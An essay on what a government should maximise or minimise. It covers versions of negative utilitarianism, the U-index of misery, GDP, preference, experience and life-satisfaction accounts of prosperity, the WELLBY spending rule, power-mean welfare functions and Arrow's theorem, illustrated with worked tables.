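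R. N. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, argued in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that relieving misery often deserves priority in public policy, as a practical guide to increasing welfare rather than an ultimate principle. A given sum of public money usually does more for someone in distress than for someone already comfortable, and officials can identify homeless people more easily than people who could be slightly more fulfilled. Treated as a practical guide, the rule does not support the ruler with the weapon, because following it in his case would plainly fail to increase welfare.

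### Versions of the view

Ord distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism, and Smart's argument does not refute all of them.

On the absolute version, only suffering counts. If anything refutes this version, Smart's ruler does. Ord adds an objection that involves no killing. Imagine a society full of love and excitement, without any suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its joy and be left with potatoes and piped music. Nobody will suffer from the change, so the absolute version gives no reason to prevent it. The Center replies that words like "lose" bias the example, and that if we were choosing which of the two societies to create from nothing, it would not be obviously wrong to create the one whose members are entirely untroubled. This may be right about creating worlds, but a government starts with citizens who already enjoy things. On the absolute version, their enjoyment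 matters only because they would mind losing it, and a government might find it easier to stop them minding than to protect what they enjoy.

The lexical version counts happiness too, but only to break ties, so no amount of happiness can outweigh even slight suffering. Smart's argument works here as well, because a future with people in it always contains some suffering, which leaves no tie to break. Ord objects that this version would have us reduce the joyful society to potatoes and piped music to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn, even if she thinks the scent was worth it. The Center answers that the painful moment is a real victim and that pleasure at some other moment does nothing for it. Accepting this means giving one moment of the woman's life priority over her own judgement of her life. That is an odd position for a government, since it answers to its citizens.

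According to the threshold version, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Ord asks us to picture a series of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every pain is only finitely many times worse than its neighbour, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold must hold that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable difference makes a pain infinitely worse. The Center replies that Ord assumes what he needs to prove, which is that we can represent the badness of pains by ordinary numbers and add them up. Someone who thinks torture differs in kind from discomfort will reject that assumption.

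*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) gives a more surprising defence, deriving a threshold view about whole lives from premises that many people accept. The first premise is that some number of lives spent in torment is worse than any number of "barely bad" lives, which are only just not worth living. The second is that adding happy lives to the world makes it worse if enough barely bad lives come with them. Mogensen also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the comparison. Together with the first premise, these assumptions imply that even one tormented life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. If it were no worse than, say, a thousand of them, two would be no worse than two thousand, and so on, which contradicts the first premise once there are enough tormented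 lives. By the second premise, however many happy lives there are, enough barely bad lives outweigh them, so a single tormented life does too.

Mogensen does not claim we should accept this conclusion, and his paper is partly about which premise to give up. He also explains that Smart's argument has less force against a threshold view, because its defender can set the threshold so low that we seriously doubt whether anyone will ever live a life below it. And a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what a ruler should do, since he may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

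The weighted version, which Ord calls weak, gives suffering extra weight but lets happiness outweigh it. If H is the total happiness in an outcome, S the total suffering, and w a number greater than one, the best outcome is the one with the highest value of H − wS. Whether the ruler should use his weapon then depends on these three numbers. If the future would contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, a weight of 2 gives it a value of 60, and he should leave the weapon alone. A weight of 6 gives it a value of −20, and he should use it. The weapon is also a problem for ordinary utilitarianism, which has a weight of 1, because he should use it if suffering would exceed happiness.

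Ord's main objection to the weighted version is that it can make everybody worse off. Suppose each citizen wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness, where the units measure how much each contributes to that citizen's own wellbeing. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the exchange comes to 10 − 15 = −5, so a government should prevent it. The Center suggests measuring both by how intense they feel instead. Suffering might then lower a person's wellbeing more than equally intense happiness raises it, and the government would have no reason to prevent exchanges that leave people better off. This answers Ord's objection, but it makes the extra weight part of the account of what makes a life go well, and the government then adds up wellbeing as any utilitarian would. One weight is also unlikely to suit everybody, since people may disagree about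 whether, for example, finishing a marathon is worth months of painful training.

### Fewer sufferers, or sedated ones

No government is likely to face Smart's choice, but any government can reduce suffering by lowering the number of people. Smart imagined a state that issues licences for painless killing. Ord points out that if most lives contain more suffering than happiness can make up for, the best health service would save very few lives. A health ministry could apply that reasoning without killing anyone, by funding morphine and closing cardiac wards.

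Defenders of negative utilitarianism usually answer that deaths cause suffering to other people. Relatives grieve, dependants go hungry, and everyone else starts to fear the state. The Center adds that a person's life often prevents more suffering in others than it contains. These points are true of most people, but they give a much stronger reason not to kill a surgeon with four children than a retired man without friends. Some negative utilitarians answer more directly by counting a frustrated preference as bad even if nobody feels the frustration. On that view, the retired man's death is bad because he wanted to live.

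His preference would also protect him from sedation. Suppose a government treats Ada's illness with a cheap drug that makes her sleep twenty hours a day. Her suffering falls nearly to zero, and her relatives have no need to grieve. If she is dying and asks for the drug, a doctor may be right to give it to her. If she is not dying and wants to see her friends, the government has wronged her. We can explain that wrong by what she wanted or by the pleasures she has missed, but not by how much she suffered.

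Discouraging births is harder to exclude. A government could reduce future misery by paying its poorest citizens not to have children, and children who never exist have no preferences to frustrate. The objection that they would have had happy lives on balance won't persuade the many people who doubt that we have any reason to create happy people. The better objections are that the government is tempting parents to give up something important because they are poor, and that it should do something about their poverty instead. Popper could make the second objection, since he called for the least avoidable suffering "for all", which most naturally means for people who exist to benefit.

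### Measuring misery

A government that wants to reduce suffering has to find out how much there is. *Developments in the measurement of subjective well-being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) proposed the U-index (for "unpleasant"), a "misery index of sorts" that measures the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state.

Respondents divide the previous day into episodes and rate how strongly they felt various emotions during each, from 0 (not at all) to 6. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest negative emotion is rated higher than the strongest positive one. A person's index for the day is the share of total episode time spent in unpleasant episodes. A group's index is the average of its members' indices.

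Ada's day might look like this:

| Episode | Hours | Strongest positive | Strongest negative | Unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up, breakfast | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Bus to work | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Work | 7 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Bus home | 1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Clinic | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Dinner with a friend | 2 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Television | 2 | 3 | 2 | No |

She is awake for 16 hours and spends 2.5 of them in an unpleasant state, so her index is 2.5 ÷ 16, or about 16 per cent. The bus home isn't included in the 2.5 hours, because a tie doesn't count as unpleasant.

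With this method, Ada and Carla don't have to use the scale in the same way. If Carla never goes above 4, her index is still correct as long as she rates good and bad feelings in the same way. The economist William Nordhaus objected that feelings have no natural zero or unit, so nobody can compare their strength, even within one person. Krueger and colleagues replied that people who can tell whether something hurts more or less than before can presumably also tell whether it is more painful than pleasant.

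In their 2006 American telephone survey, the average index was 18.6 per cent. It was 22.5 per cent for people in households with incomes below $30,000 and 15.7 per cent for those above $100,000. Misery was also unevenly spread. In the Columbus study, the fifth of women with the worst scores spent 57.5 per cent of their time in an unpleasant state. Each woman described a single day, so some were probably just having a bad one, but a government that wanted to reduce misery should still find out who has such days regularly.

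Frijters and colleagues, who prefer to measure life satisfaction, object that diaries of this kind are expensive, that people leave out embarrassing episodes, and that the method produces unlikely results, such as the finding that unemployment does not make people unhappy. The last objection does not apply to the American telephone survey, in which unemployed people had a significantly higher U-index than people with jobs.

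A more serious limit is that the index ignores intensity. Krueger and colleagues compare it to a poverty rate, which counts the people below the line but not how far below it they are. If a new treatment lowered Ada's pain at the clinic from 5 to 3, her index would stay the same. An hour of agony counts the same as an hour of irritation on a late bus. The threshold and weighted versions of negative utilitarianism both depend on how bad suffering is, which the index leaves out so that nobody has to compare one person's ratings with another's.

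The index also covers only waking hours. A pill that made Ada sleep through the bus ride and the clinic would reduce her score to zero, and if she died, the national average would no longer include her. An official who used the index as a target would need some other reason to keep her awake and alive.

Krueger and colleagues warn against deriving policies directly from their figures. Americans spent 26.9 per cent of their working time in an unpleasant state, compared with 13.5 per cent of the time they spent socialising. A government could lower the national index by shortening everyone's working week, but people would also earn less and so have less of what they work for.

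## Maximising prosperity

Whether a shorter working week would be worth the lost earnings depends on what prosperity is. In everyday speech the word means wealth, but most people who want a government to maximise prosperity want wealth for the sake of something else, and they disagree about what.

### National income

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians can update it every quarter without asking people how they feel. A higher GDP also gives a government more to tax, so it can pay for clinics, pensions and drains.

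GDP fails as a measure of prosperity in some simple cases. If Ben gives up his job to nurse his mother, GDP falls. If he keeps the job and pays someone else to nurse her, GDP rises, though his mother might have preferred Ben's care. Because GDP is a total, it rises by the same amount whether a year's growth goes to Ada or to Carla.

Easterlin (1974) raised a more basic doubt about whether growth makes people happier at all. Frijters and colleagues recount that, in his data, average happiness in the United States did not rise between 1956 and 1970, although GDP grew by nearly 50 per cent. Yet at any one time, people with more money tend to be happier than people with less. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) describes the same contrast between countries. Richer countries are happier on average, but over the long run the countries that grow faster do not gain noticeably more happiness.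 O'Connor reports that this holds even for less developed countries, which Easterlin had treated as an exception in 1974.

Easterlin's explanation was that people compare themselves with others and get used to what they have. Carla may be content partly because she earns more than Ben, and if everybody's income doubles, she is proportionally no further ahead of him. Frijters and colleagues cite a study of a Dutch lottery, consistent with this explanation, in which the neighbours of people who had won a luxury car were much more likely to buy a new car. That shows rivalry in spending, though it doesn't show that the neighbours were unhappy.

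The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers rejected the paradox in 2008. According to the encyclopedia article *Easterlin paradox*, they argued that Easterlin had only failed to find a statistically significant link between growth and happiness, and they presented data in which the two rise together over time. Failing to find an effect is weak evidence against it when the expected effect is small. In British surveys that follow the same people from year to year, life satisfaction tends to be about 0.14 points higher on a 0 to 10 scale when household income doubles. At that rate, America's growth between 1956 and 1970 would have added about 0.08 points, which a survey could easily miss. But a defender of Easterlin can reply that 0.08 points is a very small gain from fourteen years of growth. If the British figure is roughly right, the two sides disagree more about statistics than about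 policy.

A government still cannot safely let the economy shrink. Frijters and colleagues say that recessions hurt mainly through unemployment, and much less through lower consumption. In their model, income also accounts for about half of the explained differences in life satisfaction between countries. They warn that richer countries also tend to have better public services and more social cohesion, so nobody can tell how much of that half is due to income itself.

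### Satisfied preferences

If money matters because people can use it to get what they want, then perhaps prosperity is getting what one wants. Many economists have found this view attractive because people's choices show something of what they want, and nobody has to decide for Ben whether he should prefer a garden to a shorter commute.

To compare the wants of different people, officials usually ask how much each person would pay. If Carla is richer than Ada, she might pay £1,000 to have a noisy road moved while Ada would pay only £100, even if the noise merely irritates Carla but keeps Ada awake. Officials can correct for this by showing the benefits to each income group separately. Frijters and colleagues think this misses too much, because income is a poor guide to who is unhappy. Better treatment for mental illness would mainly help miserable people, but a breakdown by income would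 make its benefits look fairly evenly spread.

People also want things that turn out not to make their lives better. They often overestimate how much a future event will affect their happiness, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025). When they judge how happy a person with incurable blindness is, they imagine going blind themselves rather than having been blind for years. A voter who makes this mistake may want the health budget spent on the wrong conditions.

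One remedy is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. Officials would then need to work out what Ben would want if he knew more, and they could no longer find out by watching what he does. Better information also would not help with a preference like Ben's hope that a rare frog in Brazil will survive. If the frog survives and he never hears about it, his preference is satisfied but his life seems no better. To exclude this preference, a defender has to say which of Ben's preferences are about his own life, and that requires some idea of what makes a life go well that doesn't depend on what he wants.

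### Pleasant experience

The frog makes no difference to how Ben feels, which suggests that prosperity might consist of feeling good. Bentham held this view of welfare, and the misery index measures its negative side.

Nozick devised the best-known test of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You could choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you would believe they were real. If how well your life went depended only on how it felt, you would have every reason to plug in. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse, because we want to actually write the novel and make the friend, not just feel as if we had.

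People might refuse to plug in only because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, and then asked whether they would want to leave it. Roughly half preferred to stay, so some of the reluctance to plug in seems to come from attachment to one's present life. But if feelings were all that counted, hardly anyone should have wanted to leave a pleasant machine, and many did.

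The experience machine is a bigger problem for a government than for a person deciding about herself. A government whose only objective was to maximise pleasant experience would have to build the tanks if it could afford them, and it would ask its citizens' permission only if asking made them feel better.

In more ordinary choices, too, what people want can differ from what they think would make them happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put imaginary choices, such as more pay against more sleep, to 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of American adults. In the choice between pay and sleep, one job paid $140,000 a year and left time for six hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half.

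Across the scenarios, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time. Most of the exceptions were in the same direction. Among the Denver patients, 12 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. When the students chose between a career that followed their interests and a more practical one, 35 per cent of those who expected a difference in happiness chose the practical career despite expecting to be happier in the other. As a check, the researchers also offered a choice between an apple and an orange, where little except enjoyment is at stake, and the mismatches fell to 5 per cent.

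The results can be read in two ways. Someone who thinks welfare consists of satisfied preferences will say that people also care about things other than their own happiness, such as their families' happiness and their social status. Someone who thinks only feelings count will say that the 12 per cent were making a mistake, perhaps because a salary is easier to compare than a good night's sleep. The survey doesn't settle which view is right. But the choice between them matters to a finance ministry, because in all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, people gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. A ministry that relied on happiness would value quiet streets more highly, compared with income, than one that relied on choices.

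### Life satisfaction

When people rate their lives as a whole, they can consider their work and families as well as their moods. Benjamin and colleagues tried three happiness questions with the Denver patients, and predictions of life satisfaction matched the patients' choices most closely, with mismatches in 11 per cent of cases.

A rating can still be high for a bad reason. Suppose Ben gives his life an 8, partly because he believes his pension is safe, but his employer has secretly spent it. By this measure his life is going well, and an official who told him the truth would make it worse. Frijters and colleagues list some practical faults. People can lie, the wording of a questionnaire can change the answers, and ratings fluctuate so much that only large samples give precise results. Small children and people with severe dementia cannot answer at all, though they are citizens too. Frijters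 and colleagues suggest using their carers' ratings until someone finds a better method.

It is not clear what the question measures. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers who use the answers make different assumptions about whether people are rating their own lives or their families', and over what period. If Ben includes his daughter's troubles in his rating and she includes them in hers, a government that adds up the ratings will count her troubles twice.

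*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that satisfaction with life is not what people want most. The researchers asked Americans recruited online to rate 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then to choose between small changes to those ratings, such as 2 more points of financial security or 6 more points of having their traditions honoured. Someone who chooses the 2 points values a point of financial security at least three times as much as a point of having their traditions honoured. From 574,282 such choices by 896 people, the researchers estimated how much a point of each aspect was worth compared with the average aspect.

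For parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67 times the average. Other aspects of family life, money and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, and "how satisfied you are with your life" was worth only about twice the average. Some respondents may have wanted to look like good parents. Socially desirable aspects did score higher, but social desirability explained only 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The sample was also younger and better educated than the American public. In a later version of the abstract, Benjamin and colleagues still rank family, money and health highest but also describe happiness and life satisfaction as important.

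The low value placed on life satisfaction is weaker evidence against using it as a measure than it looks. Respondents had to imagine being more satisfied while everything else in their lives stayed the same. A parent might give up a great deal for her child's health and very little for a higher rating alone, yet still rate her life much higher when the child recovers. Advocates of life satisfaction want to use the rating to summarise how people's lives are going, so nobody has to desire a higher rating for its own sake. But this works only if ratings rise most when people get what they care about most, and people's preference for money over predicted happiness is a reason to doubt that this always happens.

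### People who have learned to want little

A person who has never had much may stop wanting more. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The political theorist Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen has argued that a landless labourer or a housewife under her husband's control may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because hoping for more would be too painful. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes a woman in Kerala who carried bricks for years at lower pay than men, with no chance of promotion, and seems to have regarded this as how things were.

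Such people are a problem for defining prosperity as either satisfied preferences or life satisfaction. If the brick carrier wants no promotion, denying her one frustrates no preference. If she rates her life a 7, she appears to need less help than an anxious lawyer who gives his a 5. A government could even improve its measured results by lowering people's hopes, for example by closing a university to women and waiting for a generation that no longer expects to attend.

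Yet people who adapt are not always deceiving themselves. Someone who loses his sight may, after some hard years, find new work and new pleasures and sincerely call his life good. The Happier Lives Institute would say that an outsider who still pities him is mistaken. Nussbaum would say that an outsider who objects to the brick carrier's wages sees something the brick carrier has missed. In both cases the person living the life judges it better than the outsider does, and we can't tell from the size of the gap whom to believe. It seems relevant that other people kept the brick carrier down and could stop, whereas nobody can restore the blind man's sight. But that difference concerns injustice, which people's ratings of their own lives don't measure.

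Sen proposes looking instead at what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. A monk who fasts and a labourer who can't afford food may eat equally little, but the monk could choose to eat more. Income is a poor guide to capabilities, because people differ in what they can do with it. Because of her illness, Ada needs more money than Ben to get to work or visit a friend. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, education of the senses and imagination, friendship, play and some control over one's surroundings. She holds that every government owes its citizens a minimum of each. On this view, the brick carrier is badly off whatever she says about her life, because she has no real chance of better work.

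Capabilities are a poor measure of prosperity when people have good opportunities but unhappy lives. Ben might have his health, an education, a vote and plenty of free evenings, and still be lonely. A government that aimed only to provide capabilities would have nothing more to do for him. Many liberals would accept that, since they think how Ben spends his evenings is his own business. But government's purpose would then be to provide opportunities, which is different from maximising prosperity.

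It is also unclear how anyone could maximise ten capabilities at once. Nussbaum denies that more of one makes up for too little of another, and Sen has declined to fix a list or a set of weights. Anyone who wants a single number has to find the weights elsewhere. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) proposes taking them from the public. In its survey, about 4,600 Americans chose between combinations of different aspects of life, and they gave high value to happiness and life satisfaction, and also to family, health, security, values and freedoms. Such an index could include freedom even where it makes nobody happier. But its weights would come from people's preferences, so the brick carrier's low expectations would lower the value the index placed on her promotion.

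### The WELLBY and the spending rule

Frijters and colleagues compare policies using the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Raising Ada's life satisfaction from 3 to 5 for three years produces 6 WELLBYs.

They take the size of the budget as given, because elected politicians decide it. Officials then rank every possible measure by the WELLBYs it adds per pound and fund the measures in order, from the best downwards, until the money runs out. The last measure they can afford sets a cut-off ratio, written λ. A new proposal deserves money if

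extra WELLBYs ÷ net cost > λ.

Once officials know λ, a department can judge a proposal by itself, without comparing it with everything else the state might do.

Suppose a city has £10 million a year and four proposals. The costs and numbers of people in this table are invented, but the effects on each person come from the estimates that Frijters and colleagues list.

| Proposal | Yearly cost | People who benefit | Points each | WELLBYs | WELLBYs per £1m |
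|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy for depression | £2m | 1,000 who recover | 0.71 | 710 | 355 |
| Help with finding work | £3m | 1,500 who find jobs | 0.46 | 690 | 230 |
| Ten hectares of parkland | £5m | 20,000 who live nearby | 0.031 | 620 | 124 |
| Support for working from home | £4m | 30,000 who stop driving an hour to work | 0.012 | 360 | 90 |

The first three proposals use up the budget, so λ is 124 WELLBYs per £1 million, or about £8,100 per WELLBY. The ratio for the working-from-home support is below λ. Costs are net of savings, so if the therapy also saved £500,000 in unemployment benefits, its ratio would rise to 473.

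The ranking depends on which estimates are used. The figure of 0.012 for an hour's commute by car comes from British data, while a German estimate on the same list is 0.151. With the German figure, support for working from home yields more than 1,100 WELLBYs per £1 million and moves from last place to first. Frijters and colleagues rate their confidence in the commuting figures as low. They want the government to publish its current best estimate of each effect, so that critics have to offer a better number rather than just complain about the existing one.

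The effect of money itself is especially important. Researchers usually find that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If b is the coefficient on log income, a person whose income goes from y₀ to y₁ gains b × ln(y₁ ÷ y₀) points. Frijters and colleagues illustrate this with a coefficient of 0.2. Suppose a government takes £1,000 from someone with £100,000 a year and gives it to someone with £10,000:

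- The richer person's change is 0.2 × ln(99,000 ÷ 100,000), a loss of about 0.002 points.
- The poorer person's change is 0.2 × ln(11,000 ÷ 10,000), a gain of about 0.019 points.

The transfer adds about 0.017 WELLBYs a year, if nobody changes how much they work and nobody minds being overtaken. The gain is more than nine times the loss. Any other positive coefficient would give the same ratio, because the ratio depends only on the logarithm.

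But the coefficient does affect how a transfer compares with other uses of the money, and estimates of it conflict. Studies that follow the same British people over time give 0.1 to 0.2. Frijters and colleagues put more trust in a study of 3,362 Swedish lottery winners, whose prizes averaged nearly $100,000. Most of the Swedes were not habitual gamblers, so winning was much like random assignment in an experiment. A 10 per cent rise in lifetime income raised the winners' life satisfaction by about 0.04 points, which implies a coefficient of about 0.42. An East German estimate of 0.5 points for each doubling of income implies about 0.72.

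If the therapy in the table cost ten times as much, £1 million would buy 35.5 WELLBYs. The same £1 million, given as £1,000 each to people with incomes of £10,000, would buy about 19 WELLBYs using the coefficient of 0.2 and about 40 using the Swedish one. A government would therefore choose therapy if it used 0.2, but cash if it used the Swedish coefficient.

Valuing measures that save lives is also difficult, because officials need to know the rating at which life is no better than being dead. Frijters and colleagues say that one could, at a stretch, use 0, but they cite a British study that put the point at around 2. An extra year of Carla's life at 9 is worth three times as much as an extra year of Ada's at 3 if the point is 0, and seven times as much if it is 2, and few health ministers would want to defend either ratio to Ada.

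### What governments have adopted

The British government has gone furthest towards using the WELLBY. Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics has asked people about their life satisfaction, happiness and anxiety, and whether they feel that what they do is worthwhile. In 2021 the Treasury issued guidance that lets departments value a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Departments can therefore add wellbeing to other benefits in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, whereas Frijters and colleagues would measure all benefits in WELLBYs.

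The Treasury's price is hard to reconcile with the lower estimates of how much money raises life satisfaction. With a coefficient of 0.2, giving £13,000 to someone on £30,000 would raise her life satisfaction by only about 0.07 points for the year. If that is right, most people would need far more than £13,000 to become one point more satisfied, and the Treasury is undervaluing wellbeing compared with income.

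New Zealand's government presented its 2019 budget as a "Wellbeing Budget". The following year parliament amended the Public Finance Act to require ministers to state their wellbeing objectives when they prepared a budget, and the Treasury to report on the nation's wellbeing at least every four years. The amendment required the government to publish this information, but not to spend money where it would add the most wellbeing.

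Bhutan's 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing Gross National Happiness. The official index is closer to Nussbaum's list of capabilities than to Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains. It covers nine areas of life, including health, education, use of time, culture and the natural environment, and people count as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of what it measures. Someone could therefore count as happy while giving their own life a low rating.

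United Nations member states agreed in the Pact for the Future (2024) to develop measures of progress that "complement or go beyond" GDP. The pact did not specify whether those measures should track how people feel, what they want or what they are able to do. In May 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a group of experts to recommend measures.

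## Adding up citizens' lives

Whatever a government measures, it ends up with a figure for each citizen, and most policies raise some of those figures and lower others. Suppose a government has money to spend on one of three policies. Policy A pays for tax cuts and a motorway, policy C pays mainly for long-term care, and policy B divides the money. They would leave Ada, Ben and Carla with these levels of welfare:

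| Policy | Ada | Ben | Carla | Sum | Geometric mean | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 5.45 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 5.94 | 5 |
| C | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 17.5 | 5.83 | 5.5 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three levels, and one very low level lowers it sharply. A government that goes by the sum will choose A, one that goes by the geometric mean will choose B, and one that goes by the lowest level will choose C, even if they agree about every welfare level in the table.

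### The exchange rate between suffering and prosperity

Suppose prosperity is total welfare and suffering is the total number of points by which people fall below 5. Policy A brings 20 points of prosperity and 3 of suffering, all of it Ada's. Policy B brings 18 points of prosperity and policy C brings 17.5, both with no suffering. A government instructed to minimise suffering and maximise prosperity can reject C, because B brings more prosperity and no more suffering. But it can't choose between A and B from those instructions alone, because A brings both more prosperity and more suffering.

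It needs an exchange rate. If each point of shortfall costs k points of welfare, a policy's score is

total welfare − k × total shortfall.

Policy A scores 20 − 3k and policy B scores 18, so B scores higher if k is greater than two thirds. Raising Ada from 2 to 3 adds a point to the total and removes a point of shortfall, so when k is exactly two thirds, it is worth as much as raising Carla by 1⅔ points.

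Someone also has to decide where suffering begins. If it begins below 3 instead of below 5, Ada is only one point short under policy A, and k must be greater than 2 for B to win. If it begins below 2, nobody suffers under any of the policies, and A wins whatever k is. Giving suffering absolute priority, as lexical negative utilitarianism does, removes the need to choose k, but someone still has to decide where suffering begins.

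Frijters and colleagues suggest asking the public how much extra weight miserable people should get, and checking whether different weights would change the decision. People who disagree about the exact value of k may still agree that it is above two thirds, which makes this easier. But Carla knows roughly how her life compares with other people's, so she has a reason to name a low figure.

In practice, whoever writes the formula often picks the weights. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for the best rules for a simulated society of six AI agents. They scored each society as 0.5 times productivity plus 0.3 times survival rate minus 0.2 times frequency of conflict. With rules to be helpful, harmless and honest, the agents reached 30 per cent productivity with no conflict, for a score of 0.249. With rules written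 by a language model, they reached 51 per cent productivity with 9 per cent conflict, for a score of 0.332. Survival was the same in both. The formula weighted conflict 0.4 times as heavily as productivity; if it had weighted conflict more than about 2.3 times as heavily, the society without conflict would have scored higher. Kumar and colleagues note that welfare economists regard any such formula as resting on value judgements.

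### A family of welfare functions

The sum, the geometric mean and the lowest level all belong to one family, the power means, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use in a model of AI-run government. If u₁, u₂ and so on up to u_N are the welfare levels of N citizens, the power mean is

W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q) ÷ N)^(1/q).

The lower q is, the more low levels matter. When q is 1, W is the average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum if the number of citizens stays the same. As q approaches 0, W approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of the levels. As q falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the lowest level. In the example, A is best if q is above about 0.4, B is best if q is between about −2.3 and 0.4, and C is best if q is below about −2.3.

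Utilitarians set q at 1, so that a point of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. Any lower value gives a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. When q is 0, a small gain to Ada at 2 counts 4.5 times as much as the same gain to Ben at 9. When q is −1, it counts about 20 times as much. Prioritarians therefore have to choose q, just as the government had to choose k. They need not object to inequality as such, because on their view Ada's claim on the government depends on how low her own level is, and would be just as strong if she were the only citizen.

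In *Welfare-Consequentialism and Social Policy*, the law professor Noel Semple imagines three castaways deciding where to camp. On the beach, Frances would have a lifetime welfare of 8, George 3 and Harriet 2. On the plateau they would have 3, 4 and 4. The beach has the higher sum, 13 against 11, but Semple observes that some prioritarians would choose the plateau. Under the power means, these are the prioritarians with q below 0. The camps tie when q is 0, because the product of the three levels is 48 in both places, and a milder prioritarian, with q at a half, would still choose the beach. George and Harriet could outvote Frances, but Semple points out that a vote, unlike a social welfare function, doesn't take account of how much each person gains or loses.

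Rawls applied the rule of raising the lowest level to "primary goods" rather than welfare, although people often call the welfare version Rawlsian. Primary goods are things citizens need whatever their plans, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, and he used them to measure how well off people are. If Ada has a decent income and full rights, she may not be among the worst off in his sense, even if her illness leaves her at 2.

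A government that applied the rule to welfare would lower Ben and Carla from 9 to 2.01 if that were the only way to raise Ada from 2 to 2.01. Hardly anyone would accept this, which is a reason to prefer a q that is low but finite.

### What officials have to compare

Robbins doubted that anyone can establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. His doubt damages some of these rules more than others, because the rules require different comparisons.

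To find the lowest level, officials need to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. They could stretch or squeeze the scale in any way that keeps the levels in order, and C would still be the best policy by this rule. But everyone has to be on the same scale. If Ada rates her life 4 points too low, her true levels under the three policies are 6, 9 and 9.5. The lowest level is then 6 under all of them, and C is no better than the others by this rule.

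To compare sums, officials need to know how large the gains and losses are, but not who is worse off. If they correct Ada's ratings by adding 4 points to each, all three totals rise by 4 and A stays two points ahead of B. A mistake about how much welfare a point represents would matter more. In a move from B to A, Ada loses 3 points, while Ben and Carla gain 5 between them. If a point on Ada's scale represents twice as much welfare as a point on theirs, her loss is larger than their gain, and A no longer has the higher total.

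To use the geometric mean, officials need a true zero. The 0 on a life-satisfaction questionnaire is only the lowest available answer. If the true zero is 3 points further down, everyone's level is 3 points higher than their answer. The products for A and B are then 5 × 12 × 12 and 8 × 9 × 10, which are both 720. If the zero is lower still, A beats B. If officials instead set the zero at 2, roughly where the British study put the point at which life is no better than death, Ada's level under A is zero, so the product for A is zero however well Ben and Carla do.

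Berdoz and Wattenhofer set out which functions are available for each kind of comparison, on the assumption that the ranking treats citizens alike, respects unanimous preferences and meets a few technical conditions:

| What officials can compare between citizens | Functions they can use |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Levels | Lowest level, highest level |
| Gains and losses | Sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Sum, lowest level, highest level |
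| Ratios, measured from a true zero | Any power mean |

The second row is incomplete, because officials who can compare levels could also rank policies by the welfare of the middle citizen. But the table shows what a government has to assume when it chooses a rule. A government that adds up WELLBYs assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is as large as a step from 8 to 9, both for one person and between people. Frijters and colleagues admit that the evidence for equal steps is limited. They cite a study in which people answered the same question twice, and the differences between their two answers did not depend on how happy they said they were. That fits with equal steps, but we would also expect it if people were equally careless at every level.

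### Arrow's theorem

A government might hope to avoid these comparisons by asking citizens only to rank the policies. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no acceptable rule can turn such rankings into a ranking for society. His theorem applies when there are at least three policies and a finite number of citizens. It sets these conditions:

- Whatever rankings the citizens submit, the rule produces a complete ranking without cycles.
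- If every citizen prefers X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y.
- The rule ranks X and Y only by how citizens rank those two, so their opinions of a third policy make no difference.

The only rules that meet all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one citizen's preferences determine the social ranking whatever everyone else wants.

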